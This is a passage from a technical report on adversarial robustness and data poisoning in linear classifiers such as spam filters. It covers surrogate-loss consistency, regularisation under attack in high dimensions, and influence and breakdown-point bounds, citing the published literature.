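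*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a condition that holds without assumptions about the data. A continuous, non-increasing loss ℓ that tends to zero at large margins is consistent for robust error if and only if ½ℓ(s) + ½ℓ(−s) is less than ℓ(0) for some score s. No convex loss meets this condition, by the argument above.

The counterexample for the other losses is very artificial. Both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and the attacker can move any point anywhere in the ball. If a classifier gives the centre a tiny positive score and every other point a tiny negative one, its worst-case loss approaches the minimum as the scores shrink. But the attacker can always make it wrong, so its robust error is 1, whereas labelling every point as spam would give ½.

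Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows which distributions cause this failure. If the data have a probability density, the usual convex losses are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique, meaning that any two such classifiers differ only where the difference does not affect robust error. For two normal distributions on a line with equal variances, the classifier is unique in this sense if the attack radius is less than half the distance between the means. At a larger radius, labelling everything spam and labelling everything legitimate have the same robust error, and no choice of loss can produce a classifier with a lower one. This is also the radius at which adversarial training set all the weights to zero in the previous section.

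However, Frank also cites a distribution for which the best clean classifier is unique but the best robust classifier is not, no matter how small the radius is. General conditions for uniqueness remain an open problem.

Consistency describes only the limit, so it doesn't limit the robust error when the loss is merely close to its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) derives bounds for that case. For the hinge loss, suppose that after the attacker's best moves, the more likely label at every input has a probability of at least 75%. If the worst-case loss is then 0.01 above its minimum, the robust error is at most 5.2 percentage points above its own minimum. Lowering the 75% to 55% raises the bound to 26 points. Labels with little ambiguity in the clean data can still be ambiguous after the attack, because it can mix the classes.

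Bao and colleagues also find that, for linear classifiers, the hinge loss is calibrated for robust error if the labels are never close to equally likely. For the logistic loss, the best score, which is the logarithm of the odds, must also lie outside the band from −γ to γ. The more likely label must therefore have a probability above 52.5% at γ = 0.1 and above 62.2% at γ = 0.5.

### Shifted and bounded losses

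The proposed alternatives are bounded losses that give a score of zero a higher expected loss than other scores when both labels are equally likely. An ordinary sigmoid is bounded, but its values at s and −s always add up to 1, so every score has the same expected loss in this case. Shifting the sigmoid to the right makes the expected loss highest at zero. Meunier and colleagues prove that the shifted sigmoid is calibrated for robust error at any radius, and Frank and Niles-Weed prove that it is also consistent if the classifier's form is unrestricted.

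This report's ramp loss needs no shift because it already starts to fall at a margin of zero. Frank and Niles-Weed show that, with this loss, a classifier's excess robust error is never larger than its excess worst-case loss. Other papers use a wider ramp, min(1, max(0, (1 − m)/2)), which has the same symmetry as the sigmoid. Bao and colleagues find that, for linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, the wider ramp is calibrated when the shift is between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

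The ramp loss also arises from the distributional attacker of the previous section, who can move probability mass as long as the average distance moved stays within a limit. Le and colleagues credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with showing that, for a linear classifier, minimising the worst-case error rate under this attack, rather than the worst-case logistic loss, means minimising a regularised ramp loss.

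Like the ramp loss, the shifted sigmoid is not convex, which makes it harder to optimise. Consistency only helps if the optimiser gets close to the lowest possible loss, which is usually not guaranteed for a non-convex loss. The shifted sigmoid is also almost flat for badly misclassified emails, with a slope of only about −0.03 at a margin of −3 when the shift is 0.5. If many emails start out badly misclassified, they contribute little to the gradient. The same flatness limits the influence of corrupted training points, which a later section covers.

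Tuning the penalty weight λ affects the length of w and therefore the width of the band, ε‖w‖, so a shift that suits one value of λ may not suit another.

Even a consistent loss can rank two trained classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose one classifier has a worst-case margin of 0.1 on every email, which gives it a robust error of zero and a worst-case logistic loss of 0.64. Another has a worst-case margin of −0.01 on 90% of emails and 5 on the rest, so its robust error is 90%, but its loss is only 0.63. Le and colleagues prove that the only losses that always rank classifiers by robust error are the 0-1 loss and versions of it that are rescaled or shifted by a constant for each label. The ramp loss can therefore misrank classifiers too. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained image classifiers that cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, ranked in the opposite order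 to robust error.

### How much difference the loss has made

A bounded loss showed its clearest advantage on artificial data that Bao and colleagues designed to be ambiguous near the boundary. They drew two classes from normal distributions and relabelled some of the positive points closest to the negative class. With a shifted ramp loss, 1.2% of the points lay within the attack radius (0.1) of the decision boundary, compared with 10.4% for a shifted hinge loss, although the hinge classifier had the lower error on unattacked data. On similar data without the relabelling, the hinge loss, unlike the logistic loss, came close to the lowest possible robust error.

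Awasthi and colleagues found almost no difference between the hinge, logistic and ramp losses on another artificial dataset, which had points on a circle and noisy labels in one quadrant. All three losses gave a robust error of about 52.6%, compared with the lowest possible 50.0%, and their boundaries were roughly 37° away from the best one.

On real data, Bao and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from each of the other nine digits. The attack radius was 0.1 and the shift was 0.5. The table summarises their results over the nine pairs.

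| Loss | Mean robust error | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 10.3% | 3.4%, 23.3% |
| Hinge | 11.4% | 7.2%, 23.3% |
| Sigmoid | 13.0% | 1.7%, 34.0% |
| Logistic | 28.6% | 26.3%, 32.1% |

They conclude that non-convex losses outperform convex ones, but the evidence is weak. The ramp loss beat the hinge loss by only about one percentage point on average, and calibration may not be the reason. At this radius, their calibration condition requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1, so a ramp shifted by 0.5 does not meet it. The shifted sigmoid does, yet it did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs. The logistic loss did far worse than the other three losses, but the hinge loss, one of those three, is also convex.

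These experiments don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the penalty either. On the artificial data, both groups fixed the length of the weights instead of setting λ, and the digit results do not compare the losses at a common λ. Even that comparison would not be fair, because the losses are on different scales. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each loss, using robust error on held-out data.

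## The best penalty under attack in high dimensions

In experiments, the data, loss and tuning often vary along with the penalty, so the penalty's effect is hard to isolate. Theorists have therefore studied a setting simple enough that they can calculate a trained classifier's robust error exactly. The inputs are normally distributed, and the number of features d and training examples n both grow without limit while their ratio α = n/d stays fixed. With α = 2, the spam filter always has two training emails per word in its vocabulary. That is too little data to learn perfect weights, but random differences between training sets average out, so the error converges to a single value.

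In the simplest version, the features are independent standard normal variables and the label is y = sign(w⋆·x), where w⋆ is the vector of true weights. The classifier has no offset and learns weights w from the n examples. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between w and w⋆, and it equals 1 when the learned boundary matches the true one.

### Alignment and length

The clean error is the share of inputs that the learned and true boundaries classify differently, which equals arccos(c)/π. At c = 0.8, it is 20.5%.

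An attacker can lower any margin by ε‖w‖∗, and the score has a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂. The attack therefore amounts to k = ε‖w‖∗/‖w‖₂ standard deviations of the score. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, prove a formula for the robust error that, for labels without noise, comes to

arccos(c)/π + ∫₀ᵏ 2φ(t) Φ(ct/√(1 − c²)) dt

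where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The integral is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can flip.

Under an ℓ2 attack, ‖w‖∗ equals ‖w‖₂, so k = ε and the robust error depends only on the alignment and the radius, not on the length of the weights. The table gives this error for a ridge classifier with α = 2 and ε = 0.5, using the squared loss with a factor of ½.

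| λ | Length of w | Alignment c | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 44.5% |
| 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 18.6% | 24.6% | 43.2% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 19.4% | 24.3% | 43.7% |
| Very large | Near 0 | 0.75 | 23.1% | 23.3% | 46.3% |
| True weights | – | 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

Raising λ always shortens w, but the alignment first rises and then falls. With almost no penalty, the classifier fits accidental patterns in its limited data, and with a very strong penalty it no longer corrects for chance correlations between features. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) gives equations for other losses too. In these equations, when all features have the same variance, λ directly shrinks the weights, which leaves the alignment unchanged. λ affects the alignment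 only indirectly, by changing the margins and therefore the slopes of the loss.

The boundary error rises with alignment, because a more accurate classifier has more correct answers near the boundary that an attack can flip. (Vilucchio and colleagues mistakenly state the reverse in a remark, but their formula agrees with the table.) But the clean error falls faster than the boundary error rises. A proof in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* implies that, at a fixed k, better alignment never increases the total. In this setting, the λ that gives the best clean accuracy is also the best against ℓ2 attacks of any radius. The two-feature example behaved differently because its features had unequal variances.

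### Which norm to penalise

Under an ℓ∞ attack, k depends on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is large when the weight is spread over many features. If the true weights are normally distributed, the weights learned with an L2 penalty are too, and the ratio is about 0.8√d for every λ. A different penalty can reduce the ratio.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and the attacker can change each by 0.005. A classifier with normally distributed weights on all of them has k = 0.40. If its alignment is 0.6, its clean error is 29.5% and its robust error is 46.8%. A sparser classifier that uses 1,000 of the features has k = 0.13. Leaving out the others might lower its alignment to 0.5 and raise its clean error to 33.3%, but its robust error would be only 38.5%.

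Vilucchio and colleagues calculated this trade-off for adversarial training with L1, L2 and L3 penalties, tuning λ separately for each. Under ℓ∞ attacks with few examples per feature, the L1 penalty, whose norm is dual to the attack's, gave the lowest robust error. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which only this penalty drove to zero as α went to zero. L1 beat L2 when attacks were strong and data scarce. With plenty of data, an L2 penalty can achieve good alignment, so sparse weights help less.

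They also varied the exponent r in the penalty λΣ|wⱼ|ʳ at α = 1. As the attack grew stronger, the best exponent fell smoothly from 2 (L2) to 1 (L1), so an exponent between the two worked best against attacks of intermediate strength.

Vilucchio and colleagues give a more general argument for the dual norm, which doesn't need normally distributed inputs. They bound the gap between robust error on the training set and on new data. The part of the bound due to the attack is proportional to ε/√n times the largest dual norm the penalty allows the weights to have. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1, which an L1 penalty caps directly but an L2 penalty still allows to be large when there are many features. This doesn't prove that the L1 penalty is better, though, because a tight cap may also exclude the weights that fit the data best.

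The same reasoning applies when the attacker can change some features more than others. If spammers can shift the count of "meeting" twice as far as the count of "prize", the matching quadratic penalty multiplies the squared weight on "meeting" by a coefficient four times as large as the one for "prize". In the calculations of Vilucchio and colleagues, the matched penalty gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the attack radius.

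### When some features are more fragile

With unequal variances, turning away from the true weights can reduce k, and a real trade-off appears. Tanner and colleagues model this with blocks of features. In their solution, the weight along a direction with variance v is divided by

λ + Av + Bs

where A and B depend on the data and the loss, and s is how strongly adversarial training protects that direction. Without adversarial training, B is zero. The penalty then shrinks low-variance directions the most, as in the two-feature example.

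If there is only one type of feature, adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that its effect on both clean and robust error shrinks at least as fast as 1/α. With two types, it still matters which features are protected. Moving protection from high-variance to low-variance features lowers the boundary error but raises the clean error. They prove that this reduces the sum of the two errors when the attack is weak enough, but it may not when the attack is strong. Protecting all features equally worked well, because a perturbation of a given size already affects the low-variance features most.

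The best strength of adversarial training also depends on the direction of the attack. When the attacker mainly changes features that are irrelevant to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error without losing accuracy, because the classifier can stop using those features. When the attack is concentrated along the true weights, there is a single best training radius, which the designer has to find by validation.

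A designer may be able to get the same result by tuning λ alone, at least for regression with the squared loss. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) finds that when stochastic gradient descent uses each normally distributed example only once, ℓ2 adversarial training closely resembles ordinary least squares with an L2 penalty that adapts during training. If training converges, the final weights are a ridge solution.

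For small learning steps, the matching λ follows from setting the gradient of the average worst-case loss to zero. Let s be the root-mean-square error divided by the length of w. Then

λ ≈ (ε² + 0.8εs)/(1 + 0.8ε/s)

where 0.8 stands for √(2/π). For ε = 0.1, this gives λ = 0.08 at s = 1 and 0.16 at s = 2, so the penalty adapts to the noise, as described earlier. The correspondence does not extend to logistic classification. Tanner and colleagues found that the clean error there still depended on the training radius after they had chosen the best λ for each one.

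### Attacks that preserve the true score

In the first table, even the true weights have a robust error of 38.3%. They make no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can push an input across the true boundary, and robust error is still measured against the input's original label. By this measure, a spam filter makes an error if it lets through an email after the attacker has removed everything that made it spam.

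*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* distinguishes consistent attacks, which change the predicted label but leave the true score w⋆·x unchanged, from inconsistent attacks, which change the true score. Consistency is a stricter condition than preserving the true label, since a score can change without changing sign. The error under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error under all label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

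A consistent perturbation has to be at right angles to w⋆, so the part of w that points along w⋆ gives the attacker no leverage. A consistent attack within radius ε exists if and only if

ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw⋆‖∗ ≥ |w·x|

The ordinary condition has ‖w‖∗ in place of the minimum. For an ℓ2 attack, the minimum is the length of the part of w at right angles to w⋆, which is ‖w‖₂√(1 − c²). For normally distributed inputs with covariance Σ, the probability that a consistent attack exists is

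2Φ(ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw⋆‖∗ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1

With independent standard normal features and an ℓ2 attack, this simplifies to 2Φ(ε√(1 − c²)) − 1. At the best λ in the first table, 22% of inputs have a consistent attack within ε = 0.5, and 38% have an attack of any kind. Both figures include inputs the classifier already gets wrong.

The robust error under consistent attacks equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller radius ε√(1 − c²). It is 34.3% with almost no penalty, 31.2% at λ = 0.29 and 38.0% with a very strong penalty. The true weights have zero error by this measure. The error differs by about seven percentage points between the best and worst penalties, compared with three for the ordinary robust error. The ordinary measure understates the benefit of a well-chosen λ because it includes many errors that no classifier could avoid.

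Consistent attacks are easier in high dimensions. A typical input has length √d, so a change of 1% of that length is ε = 0.1 with 100 features, 1 with 10,000 and 10 with a million. For a classifier with an alignment of 0.9, the share of inputs with a consistent attack rises from 3% to 34% and then to almost 100%.

More data or a better λ can improve the alignment, but no training method reaches c = 1 if the true weights can take any value and the number of examples per feature is limited. Exact recovery is sometimes possible if the true weights are sparse or come from a discrete set. For the same alignment, the classifier is more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks if the learned weights deviate from the true ones in low-variance directions, because the deviation then adds less to the spread of the scores. Boundary tilting predicts the same pattern.

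### Why an exact fit can hurt without label noise

A penalty usually helps by keeping a classifier from fitting noise, but *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that a penalty can improve robustness even when every training label is correct.

They begin with ridge regression. Let a be the squared gap between w⋆ and the part of w that points along it, and b the squared length of the rest of w. On clean inputs, the mean squared error is a + b. An attacker who must preserve the true score can shift the prediction by ε√b, which raises the error to

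a + (1 + ε²)b + ε√(8b(a + b)/π)

The attack therefore gives extra weight to b. Suppose there are four features per example, w⋆ has length 1 and ε = 0.4. As λ approaches zero, the model fits the training data exactly, with a = 0.56 and b = 0.19. Raising λ to 3 increases a to 0.75 and reduces b to 0.06. The clean error rises from 0.75 to 0.81, but the error under attack falls from 1.02 to 0.96. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1, which is lower than the exact fit's error under attack.

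For classification, Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks, using 1,000 examples with 8,000 features, only one of which determined the label. Lowering the penalty weight λ well below the value at which the classifier withstood every attack on its training set raised both its clean and its robust error. This also happened when they trained only on perturbations that preserved the true score, so label noise cannot be the only cause. Ordinary adversarial training can introduce such noise because perturbations of 0.1 push about 8% of inputs across the true boundary.

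They derive exact limits for these errors, and curves computed from the limits also show that the penalty helps. Their explanation is a conjecture supported by simulations. A strong penalty favours a large average margin, which a few weights can provide. A very weak penalty raises the smallest margin, which takes many small weights because the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another in high dimensions. Spreading the weights this way makes ℓ∞ attacks more effective.

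Flipping some training labels even lowered the robust error of the unpenalised classifier, because the data were no longer separable and so training could not reach the maximum-margin solution. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend this as a defence, since a tuned penalty always did better.

### Adding more features

The effect of over-parameterisation, meaning more parameters than the task requires, depends on the error measured. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* studies a model in which d hidden variables determine the label, while the classifier sees p features that are noisy linear combinations of them. The attacker changes the hidden variables, as a spammer might change an email's topics and so alter many word counts at once. If the classifier puts weight on features that carry no information about the hidden variables,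 its scores spread out more, but the attacker cannot change the scores through those features.

The table shows what happens as p/n grows, with λ and the training radius tuned for each case. The last column gives the limiting behaviour for the logistic loss and ℓ2 attacks.

| Error | Over the range calculated | As p/n goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robust error | Roughly constant or slightly higher | – |
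| Boundary error under consistent attacks | Roughly constant or slightly higher | Falls |
| Robust error under consistent attacks | Falls | Rises |

Over the calculated range, extra features can improve clean accuracy enough to lower the total error under consistent attacks, even though slightly more of the correctly classified inputs become vulnerable. Both trends eventually reverse. More training data lowered all three errors, and the best value of p depended on the amount of data. A small neural network trained on the same kind of artificial data showed the same trends over a finite range.

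### Checks on real data

The formulas match simulations with a few hundred to a thousand features, but the evidence from real data is mostly qualitative. Vilucchio and colleagues compared the penalties on simulated data drawn from a normal distribution. They cite universality results, according to which many other high-dimensional distributions give the same errors as normal ones. Word counts may not meet the conditions for these results, because a few words are common and thousands are rare.

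Tanner and colleagues tested which features cause the boundary error on two image datasets. They split the principal components of the images into robust and fragile ones and attacked each group separately.

| Dataset | No attack | Robust components | Fragile components | All components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars and trucks | 22.3% | 22.3% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, odd and even classes | 4.0% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |

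The fragile components account for nearly all the damage. However, Tanner and colleagues chose the cut-off between the groups by hand to make this mostly true, so it is weak evidence for the theory. They also found that protecting all components equally, or the low-variance ones more, worked better than concentrating on the high-variance ones.

Donhauser and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, after removing images with doubtful labels. Stopping early gave higher robust accuracy than training to convergence. This is consistent with their linear theory, although early stopping tests the effect of λ only indirectly.

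Consistent attacks are harder to test because nobody knows the true weights for real images or emails. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* gets around this in its experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by fitting a linear support vector machine to random features of the images and treating the machine's predictions as the true labels. The boundary error under consistent attacks rose with the number of features, as in the theory, while the robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. Because the labels followed a linear rule by construction, the experiments do not test the assumption that such a rule exists.

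## How far corrupted training points can move the boundary

A poisoner changes the training set, and the designer's optimiser then moves the boundary. How far it moves depends on how strongly the corrupted points push the weights and how strongly the rest of the training objective counteracts that push. The loss largely determines the strength of the push, and the regularisation penalty helps counteract it.

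### The influence of one point

Suppose an attacker adds a point (x, y) with a small weight t, so that training minimises the old objective plus tℓ(m), where m is the margin of the new point. At the old weights, the gradient of the old objective is zero, so only the new point pulls on them. They move until the gradient of the old objective cancels that pull. For small t, this gradient changes by H times the change in w, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the objective. Setting HΔw + tℓ′(m) y x to zero gives

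Δw/t = −ℓ′(m) y H⁻¹x, with H = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″(mᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI

The influence function is minus the inverse curvature of the objective times the gradient of the loss at the new point. A convex loss never has negative curvature, so the penalty keeps the objective's curvature at least λ in every direction. The influence of a point therefore has length at most |ℓ′(m)|‖x‖/λ.

The regularisation penalty matters most in directions where the data provide little curvature. With λ = 0.1, it raises a curvature of 2 to 2.1, which reduces the influence of a poisoned point by only 5%, but it raises a curvature of 0.01 to 0.11, which reduces the influence elevenfold. Without a strong penalty, a poisoner can move the weights most easily along directions in which the training data hardly vary.

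### A bound for many replaced points

The influence function describes the effect of a small change, but the same floor also bounds the effect of large ones. Suppose an attacker replaces k of the n training points, the slope of the loss is at most L in absolute value, and every input has length at most R. Let w be the weights trained on the clean data and w′ the weights trained on the poisoned data.

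At w, the gradient of the clean objective is zero. The poisoned objective differs from it in k terms, and each replacement removes one gradient of length at most LR/n and adds another. The gradient of the poisoned objective at w is therefore no longer than 2kLR/n. Since the curvature is at least λ everywhere, this gradient must also be at least λ times the distance from w to the new minimum w′. Combining the two gives

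‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2kLR/(λn)

For example, if the filter scales every email's word counts to length 1 and uses the hinge or logistic loss, then L = R = 1. With 30 replaced emails out of 1,000 and λ = 0.1, the weights move by at most 0.6, so no email's score changes by more than 0.6. A test email that the clean filter classifies correctly with a margin above 0.6 is therefore still classified correctly, whatever the 30 replaced emails contain. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) similarly relates the size of the margins to how roughly one can approximate a classifier without losing performance.

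Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved the one-point version while studying how well training error predicts test error. They showed that it predicts test error well when removing one training point hardly changes the classifier. With their penalty of λ‖w‖², removing a point moves the weights by at most LR/(2λn). With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the bound is LR/(λn). Replacing a point removes one and adds another, which doubles the bound, and k replacements multiply the doubled bound by k.

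The theorem does not cover the offset b, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis could include it. The usual penalty does not guarantee any minimum curvature in b, so one added point can shift b enough to make a strongly penalised support vector machine assign everything to one class, as in the earlier example. A designer can restore the bound by adding a constant feature of 1 to every input and penalising its weight like the others, which raises R from 1 to about 1.41.

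For support vector machines with the parameter C, the bound becomes 2kCLR, because λn = 1/C. Collecting more clean data does not lower this bound if C stays the same. At C = 1, the bound on how far the weights can move is 2 for one replaced email and 60 for 30 replaced emails, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

### What the loss contributes

The bound assumes limits on both the slope of the loss and the length of the inputs. Without a limit on length, the pull of a planted point depends heavily on the loss. Suppose w has length 1 and the attacker plants a point at distance r from the origin along w, labelled −1. Its margin is −r, and its pull is r times the size of the slope at that margin.

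| Loss | Pull at r = 1 | Pull at r = 10 | Pull at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Logistic | 0.73 | 10 | 100 |
| Squared | 4 | 220 | 20,200 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 220,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planted point's pull on the boundary depends on the slope of the loss and the length of the input. The hinge and logistic losses cap the slope but not the length, so the pull still grows with distance. Under the squared loss, distance increases both, so the pull grows faster. The ramp loss is flat for negative margins, so a planted point with a negative margin has no pull.

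In the two-feature example, one distant point can greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained with the squared loss. Suppose there is no penalty, the offset stays at zero, and the attacker adds one point labelled −1 for every 1,000 clean ones. Placing it at (0, 10), far out along the more accurate second feature, lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 90.4%. Placing it at (0, 100) reduces the weight on the second feature to zero, and accuracy falls to 84.1%, the same as using the first feature alone.

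This point can do only limited damage, even though its pull on the weights has no upper limit. As the weights change, the point's score approaches its label of −1 and the pull weakens. The classifier needs only a tiny weight in the direction of a very distant point to give it a score of −1, so moving the point further away changes little.

Limiting the length of the inputs also limits the slope of the squared loss. Setting the weights to zero gives an average loss of 1, so the penalty on the trained weights can't exceed 1. At λ = 0.1, their length is therefore at most √20 ≈ 4.5. If inputs have length at most 1, no margin can be below −4.5, and the slope can't exceed about 10.9. With 30 of 1,000 emails replaced, the bound on how far the weights can move is 6.6 instead of 0.6. This is more than the weights' maximum length, so the bound doesn't rule out a reversal of the boundary.

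### Bounded influence

Statisticians often call a method robust if a point's influence is bounded wherever the point lies. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) establishes conditions for this in classification, and *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) does so for regression. Their influence formula has the same form as the one above, plus a term that accounts for the reduced weight of the clean data and does not depend on the planted point.

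The theorems require a bounded kernel, so the transformed inputs φ(x) cannot exceed a fixed length. Under a Gaussian kernel, φ(x) always has length 1, so an attacker cannot lengthen it by choosing an extreme input. A linear kernel is unbounded unless the designer restricts or rescales the inputs.

For regression with a Gaussian kernel and a smooth convex loss, Christmann and Steinwart show that the influence is bounded exactly when the slope of the loss is bounded. The logistic loss meets this condition, but the squared loss does not, because an attacker can report an arbitrarily large value of y. In classification, y can only be ±1, and a bounded kernel with a positive λ keeps the scores bounded, so even the squared loss has a bounded slope at every possible planted point. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, credit the 2004 paper with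 proving that the squared loss is robust for classification in this sense. Bounded influence may still be large, as the comparison of 6.6 with 0.6 shows.

The 2007 paper also bounds the effect of replacing a fraction τ of the data, not just a vanishingly small part of it. For a loss with bounded slope, the bound is 4τLR/λ when converted to a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². This gives 1.2 for the 30 emails, twice the bound derived above, because the proof uses only half of the penalty's curvature.

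A small regression experiment in that paper shows the separate effects of the loss and the kernel. Christmann and Steinwart generated 101 points along a line with x between −5 and 5, then moved one of them to a response of 100 at x = −2. This changed the squared-loss fit much more than the fit using a loss with bounded slope, although the two had been almost identical before. They then added up to three points at x = 100 with a response of 0. These greatly changed the linear fit, even with the bounded-slope loss, while the Gaussian-kernel fit remained stable.

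A Gaussian kernel gives unreliable predictions where there are almost no clean data. When Christmann and Steinwart planted two points at x = 100 with responses of 0 and 100, the fitted curve there depended strongly on λ and the kernel width. A spammer who plants examples in an empty region of the input space may therefore control the filter's decisions there with little effect elsewhere. This is also relevant to backdoors.

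The original theorems assume a twice-differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge loss because of its kink. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, use a more general derivative to extend the result to several regression losses with kinks. The bound for replaced points applies to the hinge loss without this extension, because it depends only on the loss's largest slope and the penalty's curvature.

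Dumpert (2019), in *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines*, divides the input space into regions, trains a separate support vector machine in each and proves that a point's influence on the combined classifier is still bounded. A planted point affects only the regions that contain it, but it can have more influence there. For example, if 1,000 emails are split evenly among ten regions, one planted email makes up 1% of its region's data instead of 0.1% of the whole, so the bound for that region is ten times as large at the same λ.

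All of these guarantees weaken as λ falls. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, prove that with a fixed λ, a bounded kernel and a loss with bounded slope, small errors in many training points or large errors in a few only slightly change the trained machine, however large the training set is. If λ instead shrinks to zero as the training set grows, the result fails under very mild conditions. This conflicts with accuracy, because a shrinking λ is required in every proof they know of that support vector machines approach the lowest possible error for any data distribution.

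### Breakdown points

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad training points that can move the trained weights arbitrarily far. Knowing that influence is bounded isn't enough to find this share. According to *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023), the breakdown point is 1/n for linear regression with the squared loss and n training points, so one bad point is enough. If training uses only the h points with the smallest losses, it rises to (n − h + 1)/n. With n = 1,000 and h = 900, it takes 101 bad points.

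Kanamori and colleagues apply the same idea to support vector machines. Their version discards the fraction μ of training points with the most negative margins and uses the hinge loss on the rest. Like the ramp loss, this removes the influence of badly misclassified points. A second parameter, ν, replaces λ. The class averages determine the direction of the weights, and a larger ν forces them to include more emails, much as a larger λ does.

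They prove that the weights can withstand a poisoned share of exactly μ if

μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ)

where r is the share of the smaller class in the clean data. The condition comes from counting emails. Take 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, with μ = 10%. The attacker replaces 100 of the spam emails, and in the worst case the training procedure discards 100 genuine ones, leaving 300. Each class average has to include at least (ν − μ)n/2 emails. If that number is 300 or less, the spam average can consist entirely of genuine spam. If it is larger, the average must include some of the planted emails, however far away they are. Regularising too strongly can therefore undo the protection that discarding points provides.

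The condition is stricter when the classes are unbalanced. If only 20% of the training mail is spam, the method can't withstand poisoning of 10% of the mail, because that is enough to replace half of the spam. The designer does not know r exactly either, but can estimate a range for it from the poisoned data and an upper limit on μ. Kanamori and colleagues use this range to rule out unsuitable parameter values before cross-validation.

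They tested the condition on 200 points arranged in two spirals, replacing some of the positive points with random outliers. With a Gaussian kernel, the largest weights occurred where the parameters violated the condition, and test error there reached close to 50%. Their linear classifier could not separate the spirals even without outliers, so its test error is weak evidence about the effect of poisoning. The theorem also applies to the best solution to a non-convex problem, and their algorithm may stop at a worse one.

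A further weakness of this kind of breakdown point is that a classifier can fail while its weights remain bounded. Under the ordinary penalised objective with λ = 0.1, the hinge loss gives a weight vector no longer than 4.5 whatever the training data, but the vector may point in the wrong direction. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes an alternative by Zhao and colleagues, the angular breakdown point, which is the smallest share of training points that must be changed to turn a linear classifier's weight vector by at least 90°. Weights of zero also count as a breakdown.

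### Why a larger λ does not always protect the direction

The bound on the change in the weights falls as 1/λ, but under strong regularisation the weights also shrink as 1/λ. The stationarity condition limits their norm to at most LR/λ. Dividing the bound by this maximum norm gives 2k/n, which does not depend on λ. A larger λ reduces the relative change only while the weights shrink more slowly than the bound.

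The two-feature example shows the difference. The classifier uses the squared loss with a factor of ½ and an offset of zero. The attacker adds a point at (0, 1) labelled −1, with 1% of the weight of the clean data.

| λ | Length of w | Change in w | Turn of the boundary | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 1.09 | 4.1° | 98.7%, 97.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.52 | 0.70 | 4.3° | 98.3%, 96.8% |
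| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 4.9° | 91.5%, 90.5% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1.7° | 86.0%, 85.8% |
| Very large | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.6° | 85.1%, 85.0% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 makes the change in the weights eight times smaller, yet the boundary turns slightly further. At λ = 1, the change in the weights is about 100 times smaller than without a penalty, but the turn is only 2.4 times smaller. Strong penalties do make the boundary's direction more stable in this case, but they reduce accuracy so much that the unpenalised classifier remains more accurate even after the attack.

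When λ is very large, the weights follow the class means, as described earlier, so they point along the average of yx over the training set. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) show in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that the weights of a support vector machine without an offset point in exactly this direction once λ is at least R². The scores then never exceed 1 in size, so the slope of the hinge loss is −1 for every email.

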